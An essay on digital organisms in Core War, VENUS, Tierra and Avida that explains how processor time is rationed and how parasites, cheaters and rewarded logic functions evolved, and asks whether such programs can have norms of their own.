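# Digital organisms that compete for processor time, and whether software can have norms of its own

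## What it means for a norm to be a program's own

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself and can pass on changes to its copies. Since about 1990, researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to build lifelike processes in other materials, have filled simulated worlds with such programs and let them evolve. The programs compete for memory and for processor time, meaning the number of instructions each one gets to execute. The two best-known worlds are Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray first ran in January 1990, and Avida, which Chris Adami and Titus Brown developed after it. Biologists use these worlds for experiments on evolution. The programs also raise the philosophical question of whether anything can go well or badly for them, as it seems to for a bacterium, or whether success and failure are only labels people apply from outside.

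In an ordinary case in Tierra, based on Ray's description in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, memory is about 80 per cent full when a program executes an instruction to jump to another stretch of code. The system searches nearby for the pattern that marks the target, finds none and sets an error flag. The program has caused many such errors, which have moved it to the head of a queue. The reaper, the part of Tierra that removes programs when memory fills, now releases the program's memory and ends its supply of processor time. The "dead" code stays in place until another program writes over it.

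When the reaper removed the program early, Ray lost nothing and the neighbours gained room, so if the removal was bad for anyone, it was bad for the program. Two standards might apply to the program. One is "do not cause errors", which Ray wrote into the operating system. He could have programmed the reaper to pick programs at random instead, and Taylor and Hallam, in *Studying Evolution with Self-Replicating Computer Programs*, call the queue a somewhat arbitrary mechanism. The other standard is persistence. A program that is removed early leaves fewer copies, and this would hold under almost any rule for clearing a crowded memory. It is therefore much less obvious that Ray imposed this standard, though it is also not obvious that the program has any stake in persisting.

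### Derived and intrinsic norms

A norm is a standard by which a state or action counts as good or bad, a success or a failure. Norms apply only where something can fail. In *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran and Egbert (2013) point out that a bacterium can fail to move up a sugar gradient, but it makes little sense to say that a planet fails to follow its orbit. If a planet isn't where an astronomer predicted, the mistake is in the prediction.

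A coffee machine can fail too, but what counts as "broken" depends on the design specification, the setting and the user's plans, not on anything in the machine itself. The same machine may be useless in a kitchen and fine as a stage prop. Its norms are derived, meaning that it has them only because a designer, user or observer applies them. A norm is intrinsic if a system has it because of what the system is or does, whatever anyone intends for it. For example, a starving bacterium is doing badly even if the technician who put it in the dish wants it dead.

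Self-correction does not turn a derived norm into an intrinsic one. A thermostat detects and corrects departures from a set temperature, but somebody else chose that temperature. *A Matter of Time* (2026) therefore groups thermostats with hammers and engines as things whose function comes from a user or designer.

Digital organisms are a harder case than thermostats because their designer also made the world they live in. They run on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, whose rules serve as that world's physics. In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) counts the instruction set, the memory and the operating system together as its "physics and chemistry". Ray designed these, whereas nobody wrote the chemistry of a bacterium. This doesn't show that every standard inside Tierra is Ray's, because a person can fix the laws of a world without fixing everything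 that follows from them, and the standard of persistence seems to be one of the things that follow.

Opinions differ on whether software could ever have norms of its own. Barandiaran and Egbert say that designers or observers have supplied the norms of artificial systems "thus far", which leaves open whether future systems could have their own. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that no purely computational process can generate its own norms, because computation is something that an observer assigns to a physical process. If that argument works, Tierra has no norms of its own, however it operates. But the premise is disputable. Someone who thinks that a machine left running overnight in an empty building is still executing programs, and that the programs are still copying themselves, will not accept that the computation depends on an observer.

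A need is something that, by an intrinsic norm, a system must have for its own good or continued existence. A coffee machine requires water to do its job but does not need it in this sense. A Tierran program requires processor time to do anything at all, but whether it *needs* processor time is the point in dispute. This definition makes needs depend on norms. Some authors reverse the dependence, as in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where norms arise from an agent's need to maintain its own organisation. Using both definitions together would be circular. To avoid this, an account has to start from some fact about the system that can be stated without using "need" or "norm".

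### A history of selection or a present organisation

Any such account faces a problem raised by David Hume. As Barandiaran and Egbert put it, no number of statements about how a thing operates seems to justify a conclusion about how it ought to operate. Naturalistic accounts of norms try to solve this problem with facts that the sciences can investigate, and two kinds dominate the literature.

One family looks to the past. The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, defends a historical definition of function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping is what earlier hearts did that helped their owners to survive and reproduce. Neander (1991) states the general rule for biology: the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. The norm comes along with the history. A diseased heart that cannot pump still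 descends from hearts that could, so pumping is still its function and it counts as defective. Millikan's main complaint against analyses that leave history out is that they deal badly with exactly these items. If a thing's function were simply what it can now do, a heart that cannot pump would have no function to fail at. (When Millikan calls some functions "derived", she means that an item gets them by way of the device that produced it. That is a different distinction from the one between derived and intrinsic norms.)

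The rival theories base norms on what a system is doing now. In *An organizational account of biological functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) tie functions to closure, a loop of mutual dependence among the parts of a system that maintains itself. The heart pumps blood, which feeds the body's tissues, including the heart muscle. If the pumping stops, the heart dies too. Mossio and colleagues argue that this loop explains why the heart is there and fixes, without an arbitrary choice, what it is supposed to do. Barandiaran and Egbert give an imaginary example of a norm that arises in this way. Above 57°C, the reactions in a certain cell run so fast that waste cannot leave in time, and the cell bursts. The limit depends on the reaction rates, not on anyone's choice, and for this cell, behaviour that keeps it below 57°C is adaptive. On this view, selection comes second, favouring a trait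 because it already does something for the organism.

The two accounts differ on things without ancestors. Suppose a chemist assembled an exact duplicate of a living bacterium, molecule by molecule. On the historical account, none of its parts would have a selected function, since no selection produced them. On the organisational account, they would have functions as soon as the duplicate began to maintain itself. Programs without ancestors are common. Ray, for example, wrote the first Tierran organism by hand.

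Each account has a drawback when applied to a system's own norms. Barandiaran and Egbert compare the norms that evolution might impose on an organism to those a designer imposes on an artefact, and they reserve the word "intrinsic" for the organisational view. A defender of Millikan can answer that evolution has no intentions, so selected functions at least do not derive from anybody's purposes. Whether they are intrinsic then depends on whether a thing's ancestry is part of what the thing is, and it is hard to see what observation would decide that.

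*Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* reports an objection to the organisational account from the philosopher Justin Garson, who holds that closure also fits many simple systems that intuitively are not alive. If he is right, a program might meet the condition easily, and meeting it would show little. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think instead that closure outside biology is highly unlikely, though they allow that simpler forms of self-determination remain controversial. On their view, anybody who claims that a program has intrinsic norms has to identify the loop of constraints and show that it closes.

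### Four questions about one program

Arguments about digital organisms often confuse four questions. Is the program alive? Do its parts have functions? Does it have a good of its own, so that events can be better or worse for it? Does anyone owe it anything? Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, would count a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of organism or interaction. He offers this as his own conception and doubts that any definition would win general agreement. Taylor and Hallam similarly regard systems like Tierra as synthetic life and not merely as simulations, because Tierran programs copy themselves, whereas in a conventional evolutionary algorithm an outside routine scores the candidates and copies the winners. Neither position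 mentions benefit or harm, so a reader could accept both and still hold that deletion does not harm a Tierran program.

A trait can also have a function without serving the good of the individual that has it. A honeybee's barbed sting protects the colony but usually kills the bee that uses it on a mammal. On the historical account, defence is still the sting's function, because selection favoured it. Similarly, a routine in a program might have a function because it spread through a population, even if it were unclear whether the program had any welfare for the routine to promote. "Where's the good in teleology?", Mark Bedau's chapter in the anthology *Nature's Purposes*, discusses how the good relates to teleology, which is explanation in terms of purposes or ends.

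The definition of "need" belongs to the question of whether a program has a good of its own. If a Tierran program has such a good, losing its processor time can be bad for it. Otherwise, the loss is only an event that an observer may record as a failure. Even if the loss is bad for the program, it doesn't follow that we ought not to cause it. Someone who forgets to water a houseplant has arguably done something bad for the plant, but most people would not say that they had wronged it. A conclusion about what we ought to do also requires a moral premise, which neither account of norms supplies and which many people would base on consciousness or the capacity to suffer.

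### From Core War to Tierra

Programs competed for a computer's memory before Tierra. Core War, a programming game from 1984 that *Digital Red Queen* (2026) has revived with language models, puts programs called warriors into a shared memory. Players write the warriors in Redcode, a language close to machine code. In the original two-player version, the warriors take turns executing one instruction each, and the first to reach an instruction that cannot run loses. The norms here are plainly derived, because the game's rules define losing. Some warriors copy themselves, but Ray did not think they would ever become fully living, because they are unlikely to be able to evolve.

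Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989), in *Core-Evolution*, took the game's memory and dropped the contest. Every address in their simulator, VENUS, holds an instruction, and the system runs with no goal and no winner. Computing power is scarce and local. Each address has a small stock of it, and an instruction executes only if the addresses around it together hold enough for one execution. The stock then refills according to

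$$r(x,t+1)=\min\,[\,r_{\max},\; r_L(x,t)+\Delta r\,]$$

where $r_L(x,t)$ is what remains at address $x$ after the instructions in the execution queue have drawn on it, $\Delta r$ is the amount added at each update, and $r_{\max}$ is a ceiling. Rasmussen and colleagues called worlds with a small inflow "deserts" and worlds with a large one "jungles". Copying sometimes goes wrong at random, and this supplies mutation.

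Programs that people had designed, including Core War warriors, did not last in this noisy environment, but the jungles produced sturdier structures. In one run of about 100,000 updates, two large structures formed, made up mainly of two kinds of instruction. One kind copies the contents of an address, and the other starts a new line of execution. The copying instructions replenished both kinds, the others kept them running, and together they came to fill more than a third of the memory. This looks much like the mutual dependence that the organisational account asks for. But the structures did not make true copies of themselves. They spread and altered whatever they touched. Rasmussen and colleagues found it difficult to tell an organism from its surroundings, or one organism from another, and declined to judge whether the structures were alive. Without a definite individual, it is hard even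 to ask for whom an event was bad.

Ray visited the artificial-life researchers at Los Alamos and the Santa Fe Institute in October 1989. Ray recalls that only Steen Rasmussen had full faith in his plan. The others warned him that machine code is "brittle": change it at random and the result is almost always junk. Ray and Rasmussen also wanted different things. Rasmussen was interested in the origin of life and hoped that self-replication would arise from the soup of instructions. Ray wanted to begin with a program that could already copy itself and see what it evolved into. (Some VENUS runs did start from a self-copying program of eight instructions, but mainly to scatter copying loops through the memory.)

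Ray addressed the brittleness problem by building a virtual machine with a language designed to tolerate mutation. He also gave each program a block of memory that no other program can write to, by analogy with a cell membrane. A Tierran program therefore has a boundary, which the structures in VENUS lacked, and the reaper removes it at a definite moment. Ray expected to spend years adjusting the design. On the night of 3 January 1990 he let his first self-copying program run freely, and its descendants diversified so quickly that he turned from designing the system to observing it. He likened memory in this world to space and processor time to energy.

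## Tierra and the rationing of processor time

The program that Ray set running in January 1990 is 80 instructions long. He calls it the ancestor because each of his early evolutionary runs began with a single copy of it. *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life* traces it to a self-replicating program in Intel machine language, which became a Tierran program in autumn 1989. Its published code listing gives its parent as "human". Ray wrote the ancestor to debug the simulator, and in *The Tierran Ancestor* (1995) he explains that he gave it no function beyond copying itself.

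### How the ancestor copies itself

The Tierran language has only 32 instructions, and each fits into five bits. Ray wanted a set about as small as the genetic code, so he left out numbers. In most machine languages an instruction can contain the numerical address it refers to, and a mutation in that number sends the program somewhere else. Ray estimates that some versions of Redcode, the language of Core War, have about $10^{11}$ different instructions if every possible number is counted as part of the instruction.

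Tierran programs find places in memory by matching patterns. Two of the 32 instructions do nothing when executed and serve as markers, written here as 0 and 1. A short row of markers is a template. When a program presents a template, the system searches the surrounding memory for its complement, in which every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0. Ray took this idea from proteins, which find each other by complementary shape rather than by coordinates. Markers make up 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions.

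The template 1111 marks the ancestor's beginning and 1110 marks its end. One life cycle runs like this:

1. The ancestor searches backwards for the complement of 0000, finds its own beginning and stores the address.
2. It searches forwards for the complement of 0001 and finds its end.
3. It subtracts one address from the other to get its size, 80.
4. It requests a block of memory of that size from the operating system.
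5. It calls its copy procedure, a stretch of its own code that starts with the template 1100. This copies the whole program into the new block, one instruction at a time.
6. It executes an instruction called "divide". The copy, or daughter, now gets a processor of its own, and the mother can no longer write to the daughter's block.

The mother then returns to step 4 and repeats the process until it dies. Its first copy takes 839 instructions and each later one takes 813, because the mother does not measure itself again. Nearly all of these instructions are executed in the copy loop, which runs ten instructions for every one it copies.

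Ray calls the membrane around a program's memory "semi-permeable" because other programs can read and execute the code there but cannot write over it. A program may also write to the second block, where it is building a daughter, and to memory that no program owns. The operating system enforces the boundary, and the program does nothing to build or repair it. According to Virtual Life's *Tierra.doc* (1998), the manual for version 5.0, users can protect memory against any combination of reading, writing and executing. As distributed, Tierra protects only against writing, and the parasites described below depend on that choice.

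### The slicer and the slice rule

Every program in Tierra has its own virtual processor, but one real computer runs them all. Tierra's scheduler, the slicer, goes round a circular queue and lets each program execute a small number of instructions, called a slice. A newborn program joins the queue just ahead of its mother, so every other program has a turn before the newborn gets its first. If slices are short compared with the time a program takes to copy itself, the programs run roughly in parallel. While a program waits, its code stays the same apart from rare random changes.

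Ray could make the length of the slice depend on the size of the program:

$$\text{slice}(s)=k\,s^{p}$$

Here $s$ is the program's size in instructions, $p$ is a number that Ray calls the slicer power, and $k$ is a constant. (In version 5.0 this is an average. With the settings in Virtual Life's sample file, the system draws each slice at random between zero and twice the calculated value.)

The power decides which sizes have the advantage. Take the ancestor and an imaginary program of 40 instructions that copies itself in the same way. If the cost of a copy is proportional to size, the ancestor needs 813 instructions per copy and the shorter program about 407. The number of turns that a program needs to make one copy is then

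$$\frac{(813/80)\,s}{k\,s^{p}}=\frac{813}{80\,k}\,s^{1-p}$$

The table sets $k$ so that the ancestor always gets 80 instructions per turn.

| Slicer power | Slice for 80 instructions | Slice for 40 instructions | Turns per copy, 80 instructions | Turns per copy, 40 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 10.2 | 20.3 |

At power 0 the shorter program copies itself twice as fast as the ancestor, at power 1 they are equally fast, and at power 2 the ancestor is twice as fast. The difference compounds because the copies make copies too. At power 0, if nothing died, one ancestor would become four in about 20 turns, while one 40-instruction program would become 16. Each program's code is the same in every row, so which one is better at reproducing depends on Ray's setting.

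The experiments broadly agree with this arithmetic. When Ray favoured small programs, genomes shrank, and in one run that favoured large programs, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions. But the slice rule is evidently only one of the pressures on size, because size also changed under a neutral rule. In the long runs at power 1, programs of eighty-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of roughly 400 to 800 instructions then took over within another one or two million executed instructions.

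Version 5.0 also offers a way of sharing out time modelled on photosynthesis. An imaginary photon strikes a random place in memory, and the program there gets a slice of processor time that depends on how closely its code matches a word chosen by the user. The word in Virtual Life's sample file is "chlorophill", spelt with an *i* because the encoding has no *y*. It is hard to think of a clearer case of a derived norm than this matching rule, although a program that met it would get real processor time and could leave more copies.

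### The reaper and what death means

Without the reaper, the growing population would soon fill the memory and lock up the system. New programs enter at the bottom of the reaper's queue, and the reaper removes the one at the top. An error moves a program up one place unless the program ahead of it has more errors. Two instructions are hard to execute without an error, and a program that succeeds with either can move back down. Even a program that makes no errors tends to rise as the reaper removes others and new ones enter below it, so its risk of removal grows with age.

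Random removal later became an option. In version 5.0, according to Virtual Life, a setting of 0 makes the reaper take the program at the top of the queue, and a setting of 1 makes it choose at random from the whole queue. The sample file's setting of 0.3 makes it choose at random from the top 30 per cent.

Most programs in Tierra have short lives. Virtual Life prints a log covering a million instructions in a soup (Ray's word for the shared memory) with an average of 376 adult programs. The log records 1,007 births and 1,034 deaths, or about one death per 1,000 instructions, so a typical program has time for little more than one copy. Ray also reports that programs in a newly filled soup generally reproduce only once before they die.

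Under the usual settings, a dead program's code stays in free memory, where any living program may read or execute it until something overwrites it. Virtual Life provides a flag for genotypes that execute instructions in free memory. Death in Tierra is thus the loss of entitlements to a processor and a protected block of memory, and does not itself change the program's code.

The code can also outlast its last living copy, because Tierra saves successful genotypes to disk and a user can inject them into a current or later run. When a mutation alters a living program's code, Virtual Life's log format records the death of one genotype and the simultaneous birth of another, although the reaper has not removed anything. The number of individuals that have died therefore depends on whether an individual is a particular sequence of code or a particular process that runs it.

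Whole populations can also die out, as Ray saw in two communities after long runs. In one, only a few replicating programs remained, and their offspring were sterile. Genomes in these communities had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same, and Ray suspected the genomes had become too long to copy accurately.

### One changed bit and its consequences

Tierra has two kinds of mutation. Copying errors flip one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 of the ancestor's daughters contains an error. Background mutations, which Ray compares to the effects of cosmic rays, flip one bit anywhere in memory for about every 10,000 instructions executed. Enough of these will eventually break any program, so none can live for ever. Instructions also misfire occasionally, for example by adding two instead of one. A misfire does not itself change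 the code, but it can spoil a copy.

A typical run begins with one ancestor in a memory of about 60,000 instructions. After the system has executed about 400,000 instructions, around 375 programs and their unfinished daughters have filled the memory to the reaper's threshold. Parasites usually appear within the first few million instructions executed.

A one-bit mutation can produce a parasite. The template for the ancestor's copy procedure is 1100. If a mutation changes the third marker, the template becomes 1110, which marks the end of the program. When the mutant measures itself, it stops at this false end and calculates a size of 45. Its daughter therefore contains only the first 45 instructions, which don't include the copy procedure.

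This 45-instruction program cannot reproduce on its own. But when it calls for a copy procedure, the system also searches neighbouring memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and if an ancestor is within range, the parasite's processor runs the ancestor's code. The parasite uses its own processor time, so the host loses none. In Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992), an article in a University of Delaware magazine, Ray compares the parasite to someone who reads a newspaper over another person's shoulder. The parasite harms the host indirectly. It has little more than half as much code to copy as the host, so when the slice rule favours small programs, it multiplies faster and takes up space.

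This advantage lasts only while hosts are common. When hosts become scarce, most parasites are out of range of a copy procedure, so their calls fail. The errors move them up the reaper's queue, and they die. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do. Parasites can also keep a community diverse. Ray put 20 size classes of host together with mutation switched off, and after 30 million instructions only the eight smallest remained. When he repeated the experiment with the 45-instruction parasite added, 16 classes survived, including the parasite.

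Some hosts evolved immunity to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two programs of a particular 79-instruction type, the parasite reproduced a little and then disappeared. A 51-instruction descendant of the parasite overcame this defence and coexisted with the same type of host, although 14 other 51-instruction genotypes could not invade.

Other hosts evolved to exploit parasites. Ray calls these hyper-parasites, and his example differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. Two of the changes let it take over a parasite's processor. At the end of its copy procedure, the program jumps into its own reproduction loop instead of returning control to the caller. It also measures itself again after every copy, which loads its own location and size into whichever processor is running the code. If that processor belongs to a parasite, it will make copies of the hyper-parasite from then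 on. In the Messenger article, Ray likens this to a neighbour who rewires your electricity supply while you go on paying the bill.

The slicer does not detect the theft, so the parasite keeps its place in the queue and its full ration of processor time. But it now spends every turn copying another program. If anything is good for a Tierran program, it cannot be only the amount of processor time the program receives.

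Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and left communities of closely related programs. In these, Ray found 61-instruction programs that he calls social, because they can reproduce only in groups. To measure itself again, such a program jumps to a template that stands at the end of its genome instead of the beginning. If a similar program lies just before it in memory, the jump lands in that neighbour's tail, and execution runs on into the right place. Without the neighbour, the procedure fails. Ray suggests that this arrangement was favoured because it allowed shorter genomes. Virtual Life describes a second social type from the same run, in which the tail of one program and the head of the next join to form the template that both require. It worked only if the programs touched exactly, and the type that tolerated gaps prevailed. (Whether such a group is an agent in its own right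 is a further question.)

Cheaters appeared next. They are programs of 27 instructions that sit between two social programs and intercept the jump between them. They load their own location and size into the captured processor, which then copies the cheater.

Parasites appear early in a typical Tierra run, so they do not depend on one lucky accident. There is less evidence that the later sequence is typical. Virtual Life acknowledges that only a single run, of a billion instructions, had been analysed in enough detail to show how the arms race unfolded. Anyone can read the code and confirm that the programs and their mechanisms are real, but one run does not show that evolution in Tierra usually takes this course. Ray also admits that the ecological names reflect his training as an ecologist, and he expected biologists from other specialities to see other things.

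### Shorter copies and larger claims

Besides exploiting their neighbours, programs evolved to copy themselves in less processor time. The smallest self-replicator Ray found has 22 instructions. It executes 146 instructions to make its first copy, while the ancestor executes 839, so it is 5.75 times as efficient. In some runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, however long Ray let the runs continue.

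Competition experiments show how much a program's survival depends on the processor time it uses to copy itself. In a soup that favoured small sizes, Ray found that programs of 79 instructions coexisted with programs of 80 or 81, and took about six million executed instructions to eliminate programs of 93. They eliminated a shorter program, of 89 instructions, in less than one million, because it used about 40 per cent more processor time than normal to copy itself.

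The 22-instruction replicator tries to divide before it has requested any memory for a daughter, so the divide instruction fails the first time and counts as an error. The ancestor makes no errors in its first two copies, which makes it the better program by the standard Ray wrote into the reaper. But the 22-instruction program is far better at making copies with little processor time. Evolution favoured it even though it does worse by Ray's standard, presumably because a single error does it little harm.

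A run of 15 billion instructions produced a more elaborate solution. Only part of the ancestor's copy loop copies an instruction and moves to the next address. The rest tests whether the copying is finished and jumps back to the start. At the end of the run, Ray examined a 36-instruction program whose loop copies three instructions before each jump, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. The evolved loop executes 18 instructions to copy three, or six for each one copied, compared with ten in the ancestor.

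The same program also got around the slice rule. In this run the slice was equal to the program's size, which should have made the rule neutral. But Tierra measures size by the block of memory that a program holds, not by the code inside it. The program doubles its measured size before it requests memory, so its daughter gets a block of 72 instructions for a genome of 36, and therefore twice the processor time. This requires some extra arithmetic in the copy loop, about three instructions in every 18. Allowing for the double ration, Ray estimates that the program effectively executes three instructions for each one copied.

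Later settings could rule this out. In version 5.0, a program can divide only if it has copied a minimum amount of code into the daughter. Virtual Life's sample file sets that minimum at 70 per cent of the mother's size, so the 36-instruction program, which copies only 50 per cent, could not reproduce. The stated purpose of the limit, though, was to stop mutants from producing large numbers of empty cells. Other limits prevent programs from dividing into tiny fragments, or from requesting so much memory that the reaper would have to kill many programs at once.

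### What Ray fixed and what he left open

| Feature of Tierra | Who or what settled it |
|---|---|
| The 32 instructions and the search for templates | Ray |
| Write protection, the slicer and the reaper | Ray, with settings that later users could change |
| Memory size and mutation rates | Whoever set up the run |
| The ancestor's code | Ray |
| Limits on empty, tiny and oversized offspring | The developers, to restrain mutants |
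| A task to perform or a score to maximise | Nobody |
| Parasites, immunity, social programs, cheaters and the unrolled loop | Evolution during the runs |

Ray told the Messenger that nothing was predefined except the ability to reproduce and evolve, and the "physics and chemistry" of the world. This is fair only if "physics" is read broadly, to include the rules for which programs may run another program's code, how much processor time each program gets and what counts as an error. Ray did not plan the results, however, and said he had no idea such a variety of types would appear.

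Ray sums up the outcome by writing that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". A fitness function is a rule that scores candidates in an evolutionary algorithm, and no Tierran program formulates one. But what a parasite has to do to leave copies depends partly on code that evolved and that nobody chose. The 45-instruction parasite thrives among ancestors, cannot reproduce alone and soon dies out among immune hosts. Its code and Ray's rules are the same in all three cases, and only the neighbours differ. Ray therefore did not set the parasite's standard of success, whether or not success matters to the parasite. He also drew the bolder conclusion that life is "rather easy" to create, although Tierra later stopped producing new kinds of organism.

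The hand-written ancestor may be the least essential item in the table. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, began with random 32-byte programs and no replicator. Self-replication arose from random mutations and encounters between pairs of programs. Unlike Tierra, however, their world has designed tasks.

Ray wrote that all selection so far had acted on "wild" programs that did no useful work. He proposed inserting pieces of practical software into the genomes of digital organisms and rewarding each organism with processor time according to how well its piece performed. Avida similarly rewards its organisms for carrying out logical operations, and *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) describes those rewards as defined from outside.

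## Avida and processor time as a reward for tasks

Before Avida, the physicist Chris Adami tried rewarding programs for useful work in Tierra. According to Ofria and Wilke's *Avida*, in 1992 he began comparing the numbers each program read with the numbers it output. If an output was the sum of two inputs, the program received extra processor time. If this was more time than the addition had taken, the program could use the difference to copy itself. Some simple tasks did evolve, but Tierra limited the experiments he could do. In the summer of 1993, Charles Ofria and Titus Brown joined him to build a new system, Avida.

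### One organism to a cell

Tierran programs share one memory, so a parasite can run its neighbour's code. Each Avida organism has its own memory, which holds its genome and, while it reproduces, the unfinished copy. Instructions that look for a template search only that memory. Under the usual settings, no organism can read or write another's code, so Tierran-style parasites cannot form.

Users can enable parasites by adding an instruction that inserts code into another organism's memory. Unlike Tierran parasites, these run on the host's processor time, so they slow the host down or kill it by taking all of that time.

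The Avida world has a fixed number of cells, and each cell holds at most one organism. In many experiments the cells form a grid in which each has eight neighbours. When an organism divides, Avida puts the daughter into the parent's cell or a neighbouring one, and any organism already there dies. The experimenter decides whether the daughter replaces a random occupant or the oldest. With random replacement, about half of all organisms die before producing any offspring. When the daughter replaces the oldest occupant on a grid, it replaces its own parent about 40 per cent of the time.

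By default, an organism in Avida dies only when a newborn replaces it. Avida has no equivalent of the reaper's queue, so making errors does not bring an organism closer to death. Ofria and Wilke warn that a population can lose the ability to copy itself and still persist, because nothing removes organisms when there are no births.

### How merit sets the share

The number that determines an organism's share of processor time is its merit. Merit has no units and matters only in comparison with the merit of others: an organism with twice the merit of its neighbour executes twice as many instructions in the same period. Avida measures time in updates. During one update the organisms execute 30 instructions each on average, so in a world of $N$ organisms, organism $i$ with merit $m_i$ executes

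$$I_i = 30N\,\frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

instructions per update. The default scheduler follows these proportions as closely as whole instructions allow. An alternative scheduler picks the next organism at random, with a probability proportional to merit. It is useful when one genotype dominates, because under the default scheduler identical organisms can fall into step with each other and produce odd effects.

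In the best-known Avida experiments, the rule for merit is

$$m = L\,r_1 r_2 \cdots r_k$$

where $L$ is the length of the genome and $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the rewards for the $k$ different tasks that the organism has performed. The factor $L$ works like a slicer power of 1 in Tierra, since it gives longer programs more time in proportion to their length. The rewards multiply, so two tasks worth 4 and 8 together raise merit 32-fold. If an organism executes $G$ instructions to produce one offspring, its rate of reproduction is proportional to $m/G$.

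Avida keeps an organism's merit constant until the organism divides, then gives both parent and daughter a new merit based on the tasks the parent has just performed. An organism that never divides therefore gains no merit from its tasks. Ofria and Wilke give two reasons for this delay. If newborns all started with low merit, they might never execute enough instructions to perform a task. And if rewards took effect immediately, mutants that performed tasks without dividing could take up nearly all the processor time and stop reproduction in the population.

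Suppose a world contains 3,600 identical organisms, each with a genome of 50 instructions, and each executes 189 instructions to make a copy. (These are the figures for the ancestor in the experiment described below.) At 30 instructions per update, a copy takes 6.3 updates. Now a mutant of the same length appears. It performs a task that multiplies merit by 32, but its copying cycle has become three times as long, at 567 instructions. The ratio of its rate of reproduction to the others' is

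$$\frac{32m/3G}{m/G}=\frac{32}{3}\approx 10.7$$

The mutant gains this advantage only after its first cycle, which runs at the old speed and takes 18.9 updates. A neighbour's daughter may overwrite it before it finishes. If it survives, it and its daughter can each make a copy about every 0.6 updates, compared with roughly 6.4 for the other organisms.

Suppose its descendants then take over the whole world. The reward redistributes processor time without adding to the total, so once they all have the same merit, each is back to 30 instructions per update, and a copy takes 18.9 updates. The population now reproduces three times more slowly than it did before the task evolved. An organism can't regain the old speed by dropping the task, because it would then get one thirty-second of its neighbours' processor time.

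By the same arithmetic, a task must multiply merit by a larger factor than it lengthens the copying cycle in order to spread, so a task that multiplies merit by 32 could still spread if it made the cycle 31 times as long. *Tasks*, part of Avida's own documentation, states more loosely that selection will typically reinforce a computation if the extra processor time outweighs the time spent on it.

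### Evolving the equality function

Darwin expected complex organs such as the eye to have evolved through many intermediate stages, but most of the intermediate forms are extinct. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to follow the evolution of a complex feature and recorded every ancestor. The feature was a logical function called EQU, short for "equals". To earn the reward, an organism has to read two 32-bit strings and output a string with a 1 wherever the two agree and a 0 wherever they differ, with every bit correct.

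The organisms' language has 26 instructions, and only one of them, nand, is a logical operator. It gives 0 where both inputs are 1, and 1 everywhere else. An organism has to build every other function from one or more nands, along with other instructions, such as those that read the inputs and output the result. Lenski and colleagues set the reward for each function at $2^n$, where $n is the smallest number of nands needed to build it. The table shows the rewards, with the correct output for a pair of four-bit inputs.

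| Function | Fewest nands | Output for 1100 and 1010 | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT (of the first input) | 1 | 0011 | 2 |
| NAND | 1 | 0111 | 2 |
| AND | 2 | 1000 | 4 |
| OR_N (first or not second) | 2 | 1101 | 4 |
| OR | 3 | 1110 | 8 |
| AND_N (first and not second) | 3 | 0100 | 8 |
| NOR | 4 | 0001 | 16 |
| XOR | 4 | 0110 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 1001 | 32 |

Avida rewards each function only once per copying cycle. An organism that performs all nine functions has $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) times the merit of one of equal length that performs none.

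Each population started with 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor that could copy itself but not perform any of the functions. Fifteen of its 50 instructions did the copying, and the other 35 were filler. About one daughter in four or five would carry a new mutation. The runs lasted 100,000 updates, which is nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed.

With all nine rewards in place, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them. These populations went through more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. But the shortest program for EQU that Lenski and colleagues could write has 19 instructions, and the first organisms to perform it used a median of 28. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not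 favor keeping the parts from which EQU could be built.

Lenski and colleagues also ran ten populations under each of the 36 possible regimes that withheld the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once under every regime, so it did not depend on any particular function or pair of functions. It evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when every function was rewarded. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), so the experiment does not establish whether losing one or two rewards makes EQU less likely.

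In one population, a mutation destroyed an organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, but the next mutation in the same line of descent produced EQU, and that line eventually took over the population. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, the organism could no longer perform it. So if anything can be bad for an Avida organism, this mutation was bad for the organism that had it, even though its descendants' success depended on the mutation.

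### What the rewards settle

Lenski and colleagues expected the objection that they had rigged the experiment by rewarding functions that could serve as steps towards EQU. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that the control populations show what happens without them. This is a good answer to a question about how complexity evolves. But the researchers chose the rewards, and could have given the factor of 32 to another function or to none, which matters to whether the standard of success belongs to the organisms.

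The choice of rewards affected whether a mutation was beneficial or harmful. Lenski and colleagues identified the mutation that first produced EQU in each of the 23 populations. Twenty of these mutations also destroyed at least one function that the parent had performed, and 13 made copying less efficient. The team calculated that 20 of the 23 mutations would have been harmful on balance without the reward for EQU.

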